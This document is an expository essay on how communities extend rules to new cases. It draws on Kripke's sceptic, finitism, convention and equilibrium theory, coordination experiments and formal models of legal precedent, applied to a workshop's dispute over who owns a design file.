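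Agreement need not mean majority opinion, because people often defer to others. Jackman discusses an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, in which a man called Bert tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and Bert accepts the correction. Bert's earlier usage fitted a language in which "arthritis" also covers ailments of the thigh, but he was relying on the word's meaning in the community. Most of the workshop's members could likewise be wrong about the ownership rule if they rely on a few who know it properly.

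Deference works only if there is something for the better informed to know. Jackman points out, following Putnam, that nobody in the eighteenth century could have told water from a chemically different liquid that looked and behaved like it, though we take "water" to have meant then what it means now. Water's chemical makeup could settle what the word applied to when the speakers' knowledge did not. The design file has no hidden makeup that could settle who owns it.

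### Coordination as the missing fact

Sillari accepts the objection to Kripke's version of the community view, but argues that its critics neglected the practical consequences of following a rule. In one of his examples, two friends are hiking some distance apart. At a fork, the one in front leaves a signpost made of a few sticks and stones. The second hiker could interpret it as an instruction to go the way it points or the opposite way. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they take the same path and 0 if they don't.

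If two people both go right, that is an equilibrium, and so is both going left. If they regularly go the way a sign points, and each expects this of the other, they have a convention. Sillari concludes that there is "a clear and compelling fact" about what following the rule consists in. People follow it by acting in line with the equilibrium, and those who do are better off than those who don't.

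This improves on mere agreement because it explains why people keep to a rule and why they mind when others break it. But Sillari acknowledges that the sceptic's paradox comes back. Suppose that after many successful hikes the leader leaves a sign pointing right and goes left. On Lewis's theory of convention, the hiker who conforms to precedent is right, but people can interpret precedents in as many ways as rules. The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden answer that members of a population share inductive standards, so they project the same pattern from the past and are confident that others will too. Sillari thinks nothing further explains why they share these standards.

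He also offers an evolutionary argument, which does not assume that anyone reasons. In a population of adders and quadders, people meet in pairs at random, and whichever behavior does better spreads. Two adders get 99 each, two quadders get 1 each, and a mixed pair gets nothing. The payoff for two quadders is low because a society that cannot do larger sums will make little scientific or social progress.

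If p is the share of adders, an adder gets 99p on average and a quadder gets 1 − p, so the two are equal when p is 0.01. Once more than 1% of the population are adders, adding does better and spreads until everybody adds. Sillari reverses the shares at this tipping point, giving 99% adders and 1% quadders, but correcting them strengthens his argument.

Payoffs like these can eliminate a bent rule that serves people badly. They help less in choosing between the register rule and the bringer rule, since a workshop might do well with either. Quadders do worse than adders only because sums with larger numbers come up.

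### Finitism

Barry Barnes and David Bloor, the founders of the Edinburgh School in the sociology of scientific knowledge, have developed a more radical view, meaning finitism, since the late 1970s. Kusch (2004) defends it in *Meaning Finitism and Truth*. On this view, nothing fixes whether a term applies to a new case until people apply it and others accept the application, so a term's extension is not determined in advance of its use.

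Barnes, in *Concept Application as Social Activity*, imagines a society whose members learn the words "child" and "fetus" from examples that others point out. Their examples of fetuses are all animal embryos, known from laboratories and research stations. When they first talk about what grows in the human womb, some call it an unborn child and others call it a fetus. Each side argues that it most resembles the examples of the word they chose. It resembles both sets of examples to some extent, and there is no scale for measuring the two resemblances. Barnes concludes that neither side is irrational.

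A definition would not settle the matter either. If the members define a child as a viable human being, they still have to decide what counts as viable, another word they learned from examples. If one side argues that the thing in the womb grows continuously into a child, the other can reply that a caterpillar is not a butterfly. In Barnes's view, which usage prevails depends on circumstances, and often on people's interests. Until one does, a general statement such as "children are viable" is not determinately true or false.

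This describes the dispute over the design file well. Chen benefits if drawing a file counts as bringing it in, and Dana benefits if the computer's list counts as a register. Both can defend their way of continuing the practice without being confused or dishonest.

But Barnes extends the account to routine cases. The next cat also differs in some way from every earlier cat, so existing usage does not determine that it is a cat. People automatically agree that it is one, and without much agreement of this kind they could not distinguish correct from incorrect usage. Barnes does not equate correct usage with automatic usage, however, because a community can reject its own routine. For example, doctors routinely distinguish the living from the dead, but they could later decide that they had been doing it wrongly.

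Finitism goes too far when applied to ownership. Suppose Ana bought a chisel, brought it in, painted her name on it and registered it, but it has never come up in conversation. If finitism is right, there is no fact yet about whether the chisel is hers. But a thief who takes it tonight takes Ana's chisel, and members rely on facts of this kind whenever they leave tools on the racks overnight. A finitist can reply that everyone would immediately agree about whose chisel it is, so nothing practical is in doubt. That may be true, but then the chisel and the design file differ in an important way even before anyone has judged either.

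Bloor and Crispin Wright both arrived at finitism by rejecting Platonism, the view that a term gets its meaning from an abstract extension that exists independently of how anyone classifies things. A middle position also rejects Platonism but holds that some applications are correct in advance. The correct use of basic words, such as words for colors, may depend on how competent people would respond in suitable conditions. If so, a ripe tomato in a closed box is already red, because competent people would see it as red if they opened the box in daylight. Similarly, the chisel is already Ana's if every competent member who knew the facts would say so, but the file has no settled owner if such members would still disagree.

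This puts the boundary of indeterminacy in a sensible place, but it also brings back the main difficulty with dispositionalism, which is how to describe competent people and suitable conditions without mentioning the correct answer. The difficulty is greater for ownership than for color, because people cannot see whose chisel it is by looking at it. They have to work it out from entries, sales and other events, and they can all make the same mistake.

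### Copying precedents

Millikan's *Language Conventions Made Simple* gives a different account of convention, which helps explain why straight rules disagree so often. It describes conventions as patterns that people reproduce and that spread partly through precedent, rather than simply because they work better than any alternative.

People who copy a practice work from finitely many precedents, and they may copy different features of them. Suppose two apprentices leave the workshop and each starts a new one. One copies the use of a register, and the other copies the habit of treating whoever brings in a tool as its owner. Both are carrying on the old workshop's convention, and their copying does not show that only one of them is doing so correctly. Millikan takes up Lewis's idea that conventions are inherently open to more than one interpretation.

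In English, for example, to "key" a car now means to scratch its paint maliciously with a key. English speakers had long made verbs out of nouns, but those precedents did not determine that this verb would mean scratching the car rather than unlocking it. Armstrong argues that people can quickly expand their conventions to include new word meanings, or shift them to change the meanings of old words. If the same is true of ownership, the members may be able to settle what happens to files without waiting for a long practice to develop.

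On Millikan's approach, a convention also has a function, which is roughly the effect that leads people to keep copying it. *Ruth G. Millikan's Conventionalism and Law* argues that her approach can explain why legal rules are open to dispute, while Lewis's cannot. A convention's function may favor one continuation over another. If people copied the workshop's practice because it lets them buy and sell tools safely, that supports Ben's claim to the plane. The function is less useful for deciding who owns the file. Giving the file to Chen would encourage members to draw templates, while giving it to Dana would make ownership easy to look up, and the practice may have spread for both kinds of reason.

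### Bent rivals and straight rivals

The 2027 rule and the bringer rule both compete with the register rule, but they pose different problems.

No finite record can exclude all the bent rivals, so ruling them out requires something else, such as Lewis's basic distinction between straight and bent, or shared inductive standards. Philosophers disagree about which of these justifies ignoring the 2027 rule, but the workshop's members don't need to settle that question. None of them would propose the rule, and they would immediately correct a newcomer who did.

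Straight rivals are much less numerous, and sensible people do propose them. Lewis's distinction does not separate the register rule from the bringer rule, because both are straight. Shared inductive standards do not separate them either if the members find both rules natural. Ordinary evidence often shows which rule is correct. One dispute over a tool that someone had sold, or an old set of minutes, might be enough. If nothing in the practice favors either rule, the members still have to decide between them.

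Solving one problem would not solve the other. Chen and Dana could have a complete answer to Kripke's sceptic and still not know who owns the file. And if the members voted that files belong to whoever drew them, the sceptic could still ask what makes one way of applying that decision to the next file correct rather than another.

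## Why an equilibrium leaves unseen situations open

The workshop's members all do better when they agree about who owns what. But their shared interest in agreeing often can't settle the cases that the record leaves open, because several different ways of agreeing would serve them equally well.

In game theory, a strategy specifies an action for every situation in which a person might have to act, including situations that never come up. Ben's strategy covers what he does when somebody reaches for his chisel, and also what he would do if somebody sold copies of his drawings. An equilibrium is a combination of these complete plans, one for each person, not just the actions people take. An observer sees only the path of play, meaning the situations that arise and what people do in them, and the rest of each plan is off the path.

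Suppose k situations have not come up yet, each has two equilibria, such as "Chen sells copies of the file and Dana keeps off" and the reverse, and what people do in one situation doesn't change what they stand to gain in another. Any choice of one equilibrium for each situation then makes a complete equilibrium, because nobody could gain by acting differently anywhere. This gives 2ᵏ complete equilibria, which all share the same history because they differ only in situations that nobody has faced. Ten unseen situations give 1,024 equilibria, and thirty give more than a billion.

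In the workshop, ten further disputes also left 1,024 extensions open, but some of those might have been arrangements that no community could keep up. Here each of the 1,024 is stable once people expect it, so knowing that the members are sensible and self-interested doesn't help the observer eliminate any. The count changes if the situations are linked, for example because whoever loses the file takes revenge over the tools.

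### Beliefs that nobody has tested

The members may know little more than the observer about what the others would do off the path of play. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium that allows for this. Each person's strategy must be a best response to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must be correct along the path of play but can be wrong off it. As long as people keep playing such an equilibrium, they see nothing that contradicts their beliefs.

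For example, suppose Gita often needs Ben's plane when Ben is at home. Going round to ask is 1 unit of trouble for Gita. Taking the plane without asking would be no trouble if Ben didn't mind, and 5 units if Ben made a scene. Gita believes Ben would make a scene, so Gita always asks. In fact Ben wouldn't mind. Always asking makes sense given Gita's belief, but it also means Gita never tests that belief. This is not an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, because if Gita knew Ben's actual strategy, Gita would avoid a unit of trouble by taking the plane without asking.

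Hal also asks every time, but only for the chat, and correctly believes that Ben wouldn't mind if Hal didn't ask. Gita and Hal behave identically while holding opposite beliefs about what would happen to someone who didn't ask. An observer might conclude from their behavior that the workshop has a rule against borrowing without permission, and Gita would agree, but Hal would not.

Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) explain that mistaken beliefs like Gita's can persist even when people see how every round ends, as long as their beliefs only have to be consistent with those endings. People often also know something about what others want, so Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) developed a stricter version, in which players use what they know about one another's payoffs to form beliefs about unseen situations. If Gita knew how much Ben hates scenes, Gita could work out that Ben wouldn't make one. Knowing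 others' payoffs helps much less when an unseen situation has two equilibria. Dana may know that Chen wants to avoid a fight over the file and still not know whether Chen expects Dana to give way.

### The possession game

A simple model of property has two people who want the same thing, one of whom already has it. Biologists and economists call it the Hawk–Dove game. Each person can fight or yield, with these payoffs, the possessor's first:

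| | Challenger fights | Challenger yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Possessor fights** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Possessor yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the players ignore who has the thing, the only equilibrium in which both behave alike is for each to fight half the time. Fighting then earns ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = ½ on average, and yielding earns ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, so neither player can do better by changing. They have a damaging fight a quarter of the time.

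They can do better with the rule that Sugden raised against Lewis's definition, "the possessor fights, the challenger yields". This rule is an equilibrium here because the possessor gets 2 and would get only 1 by yielding, while the challenger gets 0 and would get −1 by fighting. If each person is the possessor half the time, each averages 1.

The reverse rule, "the possessor yields, the challenger fights", is also an equilibrium, with the same average payoff. The challenger gets 2 and would get 1 by yielding, while the possessor gets 0 and would get −1 by fighting. The rule has a practical drawback that the table leaves out, because whoever takes the thing becomes its possessor and must give it up to the next challenger. But for a single encounter, the payoffs don't favor either rule.

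People do seem to favor one. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) reports a laboratory experiment with this game in which the researchers varied how players came to possess the asset. Players coordinated best when they had earned their possession, and possession only led them to the rule on which the possessor fights. A newcomer to a community could therefore reasonably guess that its members respect possession, but still wouldn't know what counts as possession there.

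### Two possessors of the same thing

Suppose the workshop has always followed the rule that the possessor fights and the challenger yields, and everyone has always agreed about who possesses a saw or a clamp. Then the design file appears. Chen drew it and thinks that makes Chen the possessor. The computer lists Dana as the file's owner, and Dana thinks that makes Dana the possessor. Each follows the rule as they understand it, so both fight and each gets −1.

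The reverse rule would have avoided this outcome, since two people who both think they are the possessor would both yield and get 1 each. It would fail if each thought the other was the possessor. A rule that assigns actions to roles works only when people agree about who has which role.

How ready Chen should be to fight depends on what Chen expects Dana to think. Let q be the probability Chen assigns to Dana also claiming to be the possessor, in which case Dana will fight. Otherwise, Dana will yield.

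- Fighting gives Chen −1 with probability q and 2 otherwise, which averages 2 − 3q.
- Yielding gives Chen 0 with probability q and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 − q.

Fighting is better whenever q is below ½. After 200 disputes in which nobody disagreed about who possessed what, neither Chen nor Dana has much reason to put q close to ½. Their confidence is consistent with everything they have seen, but it leads them to fight each other.

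Something similar may happen among animals. Econlib (2013) quotes the economist Herbert Gintis on a study by the zoologist Nick Davies of speckled wood butterflies near Oxford, whose males hold sunlit patches of the woods as territories. Davies found that the male already in a patch always drove off a newcomer, usually within seconds. When he got two males to settle in the same patch, each as though it had arrived first, their contest lasted about ten times as long on average. Other biologists have since suggested that residents win because the sun has warmed them up, in which case the butterflies have no such convention.

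### Focal points and Hume's spear

People manage to coordinate much more often than the number of equilibria would suggest. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this in 1960 with focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone, so that each person expects the others to choose them. Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if their choice matched a partner's. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York without having arranged anything, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Terminal, and nearly all chose noon. Meeting at noon is no better than meeting at 11:40, but each person can more easily guess that the other will choose noon.

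Lewis and others call this quality salience. Sugden used it to explain why so many property conventions favor whoever already has a thing or got to it first. A person's connection to something they are holding is obvious to both sides, and people can extend a rule based on it to new things by analogy. Sugden argued that conventions people can extend this way spread more easily than others.

One of his examples is a fishing village in Yorkshire, where people gathered driftwood after storms. The first person onto a stretch of shore could pile up wood above the high-tide line and put two stones on each pile, and everyone else then treated the wood as that person's. If the wood was still there after two more high tides, anyone could take it. A visitor would have recognized the idea of first possession but would not have known about the two stones or the two tides.

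Hume discussed a case that even the general idea does not settle. Two groups of Greek colonists heard that a nearby city stood empty, and each sent a messenger to check. The messengers found that the report was true and raced to claim the city. The slower one saw he was losing, threw his spear and stuck it in the gate before the other man arrived. Both colonies then claimed the city.

Hume thought the dispute "impossible to be decided". Neither messenger possessed a whole city in any ordinary sense. The runner would have touched a gate with his hand, and the other man had pierced it with a spear. People think of the gate as standing for the city because it is the most conspicuous part, and they can see a spear as an extension of an arm. But Hume argued that whether a spear in the gate is enough like a hand on it depends on the imagination, which has no exact standard for such a question.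 In Plutarch's older version, the colonies asked three other cities to decide, which split two to one in favor of the spear.

Both colonies accepted that the first to take possession becomes the owner, and both knew all the facts. Salience had led them to the same general rule, but it did not lead them to agree on whether a thrown spear counted as taking possession.

### Learning which similarities count

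Two people can come to notice the same similarities by playing together. Alberti, Hargreaves Heap and Sugden (2011), in *The emergence of salience*, had people play a series of coordination games that were similar but never identical. At first the players did no better than chance. Their success gradually rose to about the level reached in one-off games with an obvious focal point. They seemed to choose actions that resembled ones that had worked before.

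However, different groups settled on different similarities. A player who switched groups would have known how to extend the old group's convention but could have got the new group's next case wrong. This is good evidence that a shared history can give people a shared way of extending a convention to new cases, and that the games alone don't determine which one.

*Salience as an emergent property* (2012) models how this happens. A person who faces a new problem chooses an action that looks similar to one that worked in a similar earlier problem. If people perceive some similarities more reliably than others, conventions tend to form around those. In the workshop, a convention may be more likely to form around the name painted on a tool than around who brought it in, because everyone can see the paint.

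A practice can spread far through a few steps of analogy. *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games* (Duffy and Fehr, 2017) describes a model by Steiner and Stewart in which people learn from similar situations. One way of acting spreads until it is the only one left, even though each situation has several equilibria on its own. The 2ᵏ equilibria then reduce to one. But this depends on which situations people treat as similar. If Chen compares a file to a piece of furniture that its maker brings in, while Dana compares it to an entry on a list, the practice can spread to files by two different routes.

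The similarities people consider relevant can also change. Argenziano and Gilboa (2024) discuss attempts at revolution in Eastern Europe, where it is safer to join in if many others do. Attempts in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 had failed. Poland's was the first after the Soviet Union adopted glasnost, its policy of openness. Argenziano and Gilboa argue that Poland's success in 1989 both added a success to the record and changed which earlier attempts people thought were similar enough to their own to learn from. The failures of 1956 and 1968 no longer seemed to be good precedents.

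### Carrying a precedent into a similar game

Groups often stick with whatever happened first. In a 1991 experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues, which Duffy and Fehr review, each player repeatedly chose a whole number from 1 to 7 and earned more the closer it was to the group's median. Any of the seven numbers could have become the convention, but the median in later rounds was the same as in the first, so chance in the first round determined the convention.

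That game stayed the same from round to round. Duffy and Fehr tested whether a precedent survives a change of game. Their players faced these payoffs, in which T is the reward for choosing Y when the other person chooses X:

| Your payoff | Other plays X | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **You play X** | 20 | 0 |
| **You play Y** | T | 10 |

When T is between 10 and 20, the game is a stag hunt. Both players do best by choosing X together, but X is risky because a person who chooses it alone gets nothing. When T is above 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which Y pays more in any single round whatever the other person does. Each player met random, anonymous partners within a fixed group of ten. After each round, a player rolled a die, and the series ended on a six, so there was always a 5/6 chance of another round. Players could therefore in principle sustain X in the prisoner's dilemma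 too, because they could react later to those who chose Y.

In some sessions T switched between 15 and 25, and in others between 10 and 30. Half of the treatments started with the stag hunt and half with the prisoner's dilemma. In both orders, players chose X more often in the stag hunt. A group that had learned to play X together never carried this over to the prisoner's dilemma. A habit of playing Y sometimes carried over in either direction, but usually didn't.

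The result limits how much one can expect from precedent, though the new game in this experiment gave people a reason to abandon the old practice. With T at 25, someone whose partner chooses X earns 25 by choosing Y and 20 by sticking to X. Chen and Dana have a different problem, since they may both want to continue the old practice but disagree about how to do so.

Precedents seem to carry over better when the old practice still serves everyone. In *Coordination and Transfer*, Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) reproduced the main result of an earlier experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio, in which people played a series of similar stag hunts with changing payoffs and shuffled labels. When a convention emerged, players converged on the action that paid most if both chose it. Repeating "choose the top row" would not have worked with shuffled labels, so the players must have been following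 something more abstract. Cooper and Van Huyck also found that people can extend a pattern too far. In some of their games the payoff depended on the lowest number anyone in the group chose, and in others on a different position in the ranking, such as the median. Players who met a mixture of these games adjusted less to the difference than players who met only one kind.

When people come from groups with different histories, precedent can make coordination harder. In *The Persistence of "Bad" Precedents and the Need for Communication*, Fehr first let separate groups form their own precedents in a game in which everyone's reward depends on whoever puts in the least effort. Fehr then merged pairs of groups whose precedents differed, and the merged groups failed to coordinate, even though each half had been following a good convention. The two workshops founded by departing apprentices, one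 with a register and one without, could have similar trouble if they combined.

### An experiment on whalers' rules

These games give players a short list of actions with known payoffs, but communities that develop property rules usually have to work out what their options are as well. *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that is closer to this situation. The experiment is based on legal scholar Robert Ellickson's history of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century whaling, in which crews hunted far from any court and developed their own rules about who owned a whale.

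British crews off Greenland hunted right whales, which are slow and fairly docile. Under their "fast-fish, loose-fish" rule, a whale belonged to a boat while attached to it, and anyone could take a whale that got away. American crews hunted sperm whales, which are faster and can drag an attached boat under. By their rule, "iron holds the whale", the first crew to harpoon a whale kept its claim even if the line was no longer attached, provided the crew stayed in pursuit. Ellickson argued that whalers adopted whichever rule wasted least in their circumstances.

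Wilson and colleagues recruited 144 students in 24 groups of six. Each student controlled a stick figure on a screen and threw lines at moving white circles worth a dollar each. Nobody told them that the circles stood for whales. Students could also attach a line to a circle that someone else was already pulling in, but if two students caught it, each got only 25 cents and the other 50 cents disappeared. They could buy a colored line, at twice the price of a plain one, that marked the circle as theirs. The mark is worth buying under "iron holds the whale" but not under "fast-fish, loose-fish". The students played in pairs for 13 periods and then in groups of six, and could type messages to each other between hunts.

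Six of the first 12 groups hunted easy prey, and the other six hunted fast prey that was harder to catch. Only three groups, all with easy prey, settled on a clear rule. In the last six periods, they averaged 1.8 wasteful strikes per period, while the other three groups with easy prey averaged 8.0. In all three groups that settled on a rule, someone had proposed one in the chat. One player wrote "i think its first tagged first served", and the others agreed within a few lines. Contrary to Wilson and colleagues' prediction, the groups with fast prey didn't adopt "iron holds the whale". All six made more throws that fitted the other rule.

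The researchers could not always identify the rule from the throws. If a student hit someone else's marked circle with a plain line and caught it, they could check whether the student then paid the person who had marked it. If the circle got away, there was nothing to pay for, and they had to class the throw as unknowable. They had a complete record of every action but still faced the same difficulty as the observer in the workshop.

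Wilson and colleagues formed the other 12 groups by sorting students according to how often their pairs had struck circles that were already attached. The pairs that did this less often went into six "civil" groups and the rest into six "rude" groups. With easy prey, the civil groups averaged 9.3 wasteful strikes over six periods and the rude groups 29.3. In five of the six civil groups, more than 80% of the throws that weren't wasteful fitted "fast-fish, loose-fish".

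The prey then changed from easy to fast without any announcement. A first throw now succeeded a quarter of the time instead of three quarters. In three of the six civil groups, wasteful strikes began to rise, a significant change in their pattern. In one of these groups, a player said near the end that "the rules of the game seemed to have changed", and another suggested that everyone "just keep to the old rules". The civil groups did not use "iron holds the whale" significantly more over the 13 periods with the new prey.

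The old rule still covered every circle, since a loose circle was still free for anyone. The change was in how well the rule worked, and perhaps in how confident people were that others would keep to it. A group can therefore lose its convention even in a new situation that the convention clearly covers. The numbers are small, and students who had known each other for about an hour had little time to develop a replacement, whereas whalers had years and could go out of business if they fought over every whale.

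### Going by the text

A written rule can provide a focal point that habits don't. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, studied how people apply a rule when its wording and purpose conflict. In one of their scenarios, described in Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), a law meant to prevent accidents punishes any driver whose breath contains a trace of alcohol. A driver who has used mouthwash containing alcohol violates the law as written but hardly threatens its purpose, while one who has taken ecstasy defeats that purpose without violating the wording.

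Hannikainen and colleagues, whose studies had 5,794 participants in total, found that people across 15 countries mostly went by a rule's wording when deciding whether someone had broken it. The strength of this tendency varied, and it was weaker where people's moral opinion of the act had more influence on their verdict. Legal experts kept closer to the wording than other people did. In a game where two players could not communicate, giving them an incentive to reach the same verdict made them stick more closely to the literal meaning. The researchers suggest that people who disagree about what a rule is for can still reach the same verdict by following its wording.

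McAdams and Nadler, in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, found something similar for a rule that people have just heard about. They ran an experiment with a property dispute, keeping penalties and the rule's legitimacy constant. Stating a legal rule changed people's behavior only when they had some need to coordinate. The rule seems to have worked by letting each side predict what the other would do.

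A written workshop rule that a tool belongs to its registered owner would very likely settle the dispute over Ana's unrepainted plane. Two members who each wanted to match the other's verdict would both say Ben, even if one of them privately thought the paint should count. For the design file, each would first have to guess whether the other thinks a file is a tool.

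## How much a record of decided cases settles

Members who can't agree on what their rule covers can still agree to treat like cases alike. Courts in common-law countries do this when they follow precedents, and the philosopher John Horty has described the practice in two exact models. With either model, an observer can count how many unseen cases a record of past verdicts settles.

Both models describe a case by its factors, which are facts that count for one side. Suppose the workshop's members recognize five factors when somebody claims a tool:

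- **For the claimant:** the claimant is registered as its owner, has painted their name on it, or brought it in.
- **Against the claimant:** another person has used the tool for over a year, or the claimant has sold it.

Each factor is either present or absent, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible cases.

In autumn 2026 the members start to settle disputes at meetings, and they write down the facts, the verdict and their reason. So far they have made two rulings:

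- **Drill ruling:** the claimant was registered and had painted their name on the drill, but another person had used it for over a year. The claimant won because they were registered.
- **Lathe ruling:** the claimant had brought the lathe in but had sold it. The claimant lost because of the sale.

### Comparing the strength of claims

In Horty's result model, a claim must win if it is at least as strong as one that won before, and must lose if it is no stronger than one that lost. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives the exact definition. Let P be the set of factors for the claimant in the earlier case and C the set against, and let P′ and C′ be the same sets in the new case. The new claim is at least as strong as the earlier one when

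P ⊆ P′ and C′ ⊆ C

The new claimant has everything in their favor that the earlier claimant had, and nothing against them that the earlier claimant didn't have. This comparison does not depend on the members' reasons.

The drill ruling therefore forces a win for any claimant who is registered, has their name painted on the tool and has not sold it. This covers four cases, since it doesn't matter whether the claimant brought the tool in or whether someone else has used it for a year. The lathe ruling forces a loss for any claimant who is not registered, does not have their name painted on the tool and has sold it, which covers another four. The two rulings settle 8 of the 32 cases.

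If the observer didn't know which side each factor favored, each ruling would settle only a case exactly like it, and the record would settle two cases. The observer can settle the other six only by assuming that having brought the tool in never weakens a person's claim and that someone else's long use of it never strengthens that claim.

The same method shows that the 200 earlier verdicts, all on uncontested claims, settle less than two rulings on contested ones. The winners had all three factors in their favor and the losers had none. If nobody in those disputes had sold the tool or left it with someone else for a year, the 200 verdicts settle only five cases. In one, a claimant with all three factors and nothing against them wins. In the other four, a claimant with nothing in their favor loses, whatever counts against them. None of the five requires weighing a factor on one side against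 a factor on the other.

### Using the stated reasons

Horty's reason model also uses the reason a court gives. The members ruled for the drill's claimant because of the register, so they ranked registration above long use, the only factor on the other side. A record is inconsistent if it ranks one reason both above and below another. The model forces a verdict when any ruling the other way would make a consistent record inconsistent.

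Suppose Kim is the registered owner of a sander but didn't paint a name on it or bring it in, and Lee has used it for two years. To rule against Kim, the members would have to rank long use above registration. They ranked registration higher in the drill ruling, so Kim must win. The result model leaves Kim's case open, because the drill also had its claimant's name painted on it.

Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, proves that there is a simple test for a forced verdict when the record is consistent. If R is the stated reason in a case the claimant won, the ruling forces a win in a new case when

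R ⊆ P′ and C′ ⊆ C

The reason model differs from the result model only in replacing P with R. If the court's reason includes every factor in the winner's favor, R and P are the same, and so are the two models. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) therefore treats the result model as a special kind of reason model.

With "registered" as its reason, the drill ruling covers every registered claimant who has not sold the tool, or eight cases instead of four. The lathe ruling still covers four, because its reason already included the sale, which was the only factor against that claimant. Together, the two rulings cover 12 of the 32 cases.

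| The claimant's situation | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Registered, painted, brought it in | Wins | Wins |
| Registered, long use by another | Open | Wins |
| Registered only | Open | Wins |
| Brought it in, long use by another, sold it | Loses | Loses |
| Painted, brought it in, sold it | Open | Open |
| Registered, painted, brought it in, sold it | Open | Open |
| Painted, long use by another | Open | Open |
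| Painted only | Open | Open |

Four of the 20 open cases have factors on only one side and are easy to decide, even though no ruling settles them. For example, a claimant whose name is on the tool, with nothing against them, would surely win. One other case has no factors at all, and the remaining 15 have factors on both sides.

Ana's claim to the plane is one of the 15. Ana brought the plane in, painted her name on it and sold it to Ben, and they updated the register. In the lathe ruling, the members ranked a sale above bringing the tool in, but they have never compared a sale with a painted name.

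One well-chosen ruling could settle many of the remaining cases. Suppose Ana and Ben had forgotten to update the register, so that Ana had all three factors in her favor, and the members still ruled against her because of the sale. A sale would then outrank all three factors together, so all 16 cases with a sale would go against the claimant, and the reason model would settle 24 cases instead of 12.

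### Distinguishing a precedent

A court distinguishes a precedent when it relies on a difference between the cases to reach another verdict. Mullins gives the example of an airline that refuses to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. A court finds that the airline did not discriminate, because the animal was a safety or hygiene risk, even though it was in a cage or on a leash. Another passenger then wants to bring a leashed assistance dog that poses a similar risk. A later court can't rule for this passenger on the ground that the dog is leashed, since the earlier court ranked the risk above that. But it can do so on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, which the earlier court never had to consider.

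The court then adds its own ranking, which places assistance above risk. Distinguishing in this way adds information to the record without contradicting it.

Precedents become too easy to distinguish when there are many factors. Much of the research on these models uses CATO, a program that Kevin Ashley and Vincent Aleven built to teach law students how to distinguish cases. It covers American disputes over stolen trade secrets and has 13 factors for each side. *Precedential Constraint* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2021) points out that this gives 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 combinations. A precedent need not match a new case exactly, but with so many possible differences a lawyer can nearly always find one that helps. The paper argues that even the reason model forces too few verdicts, because it lets any new opposing factor distinguish a precedent, however irrelevant to the point the precedent settled.

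### Dividing a case into issues

Bench-Capon and Atkinson's remedy is to apply precedents to separate issues instead of whole cases. To win a trade-secret case, for example, a plaintiff must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. The information was a trade secret if it was valuable and the plaintiff had kept it secret. It was misappropriated if the defendant obtained it through improper means or used it in breach of a confidential relationship.

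Bench-Capon and Atkinson illustrate the difference with a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The plaintiff, Mason, had a unique product, but others could work out the recipe from it. Mason had also disclosed the recipe in negotiations, though the defendant knew it was confidential. Bench-Capon and Atkinson suppose that the court has two precedents. In one, a product's uniqueness outweighed the possibility of working out how to make it. In the other, the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential outweighed its disclosure in negotiations. If the court compares whole cases, neither precedent forces a verdict for Mason, because each lacks one of the factors against Mason. If the court applies each precedent to a separate issue, the two together settle the dispute in Mason's favor.

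*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) estimates how many precedents this approach would need. In Bench-Capon's arrangement of the trade-secret domain, no issue depends directly on more than five considerations, so 32 cases are enough to settle any issue, and many issues need fewer. He concludes that fewer than 150 precedents would settle the whole domain, even in the result model.

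The estimate depends on having the right 150. People don't choose their disputes to fill gaps in the record, and the workshop's 200 disputes kept repeating the same one. Bench-Capon adds that the law changes and that some past decisions were biased or wrong. Still, there is some evidence that dividing cases into issues helps. Bench-Capon and Atkinson report that a program that did this made a prediction, right or wrong, in 99.5% of cases, compared with 73.1% for one that treated cases as wholes.

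The workshop's members could divide each case into two issues, whether the claimant ever acquired the tool and whether they have since lost it. The drill ruling then establishes that registration is enough to acquire a tool and that a year's use by someone else is not enough to lose it, and the lathe ruling that a sale is enough to lose it. Divided this way, the same two rulings settle 24 cases instead of 12.

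The members would have settled these same 24 cases by ruling against Ana when the register was out of date. The division replaces that ruling with an assumption that how a person acquired a tool doesn't affect whether a sale ends their ownership. This is reasonable for most sales. But if the members thought that a sale counted only once someone had changed the register, the division would give the wrong answer in the cases it added.

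### The collapse argument

The reason model settles more than the result model only if later courts keep to the reasons earlier courts gave, which they don't always do. Mullins describes how courts sometimes avoid following a precedent by adding to its reason a fact the earlier court never relied on. For example, an old English doctrine protected employers from liability when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided applying it by reading the earlier cases as covering only employees engaged in the same activity.

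The workshop's members could do this to Kim by announcing that the drill's claimant had really won by being both registered and named in paint on the drill. Kim has no painted name, so the ruling would no longer help. Under the new reading, the ruling would cover only four cases, and the total would fall from 12 to 8, the same as in the result model.

A court could expand the reason in every precedent to include all the factors that favored the winner. Mullins proves that the reason model would then force the same verdicts as the result model, so the reasons courts had written down would make no difference to what their decisions settled.

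Horty answers that reinterpreting a clear reason is a way of overruling the precedent. It removes some of the record's rankings, whereas distinguishing adds to them. Under the new reading of the drill ruling, the members no longer rank registration alone above long use.

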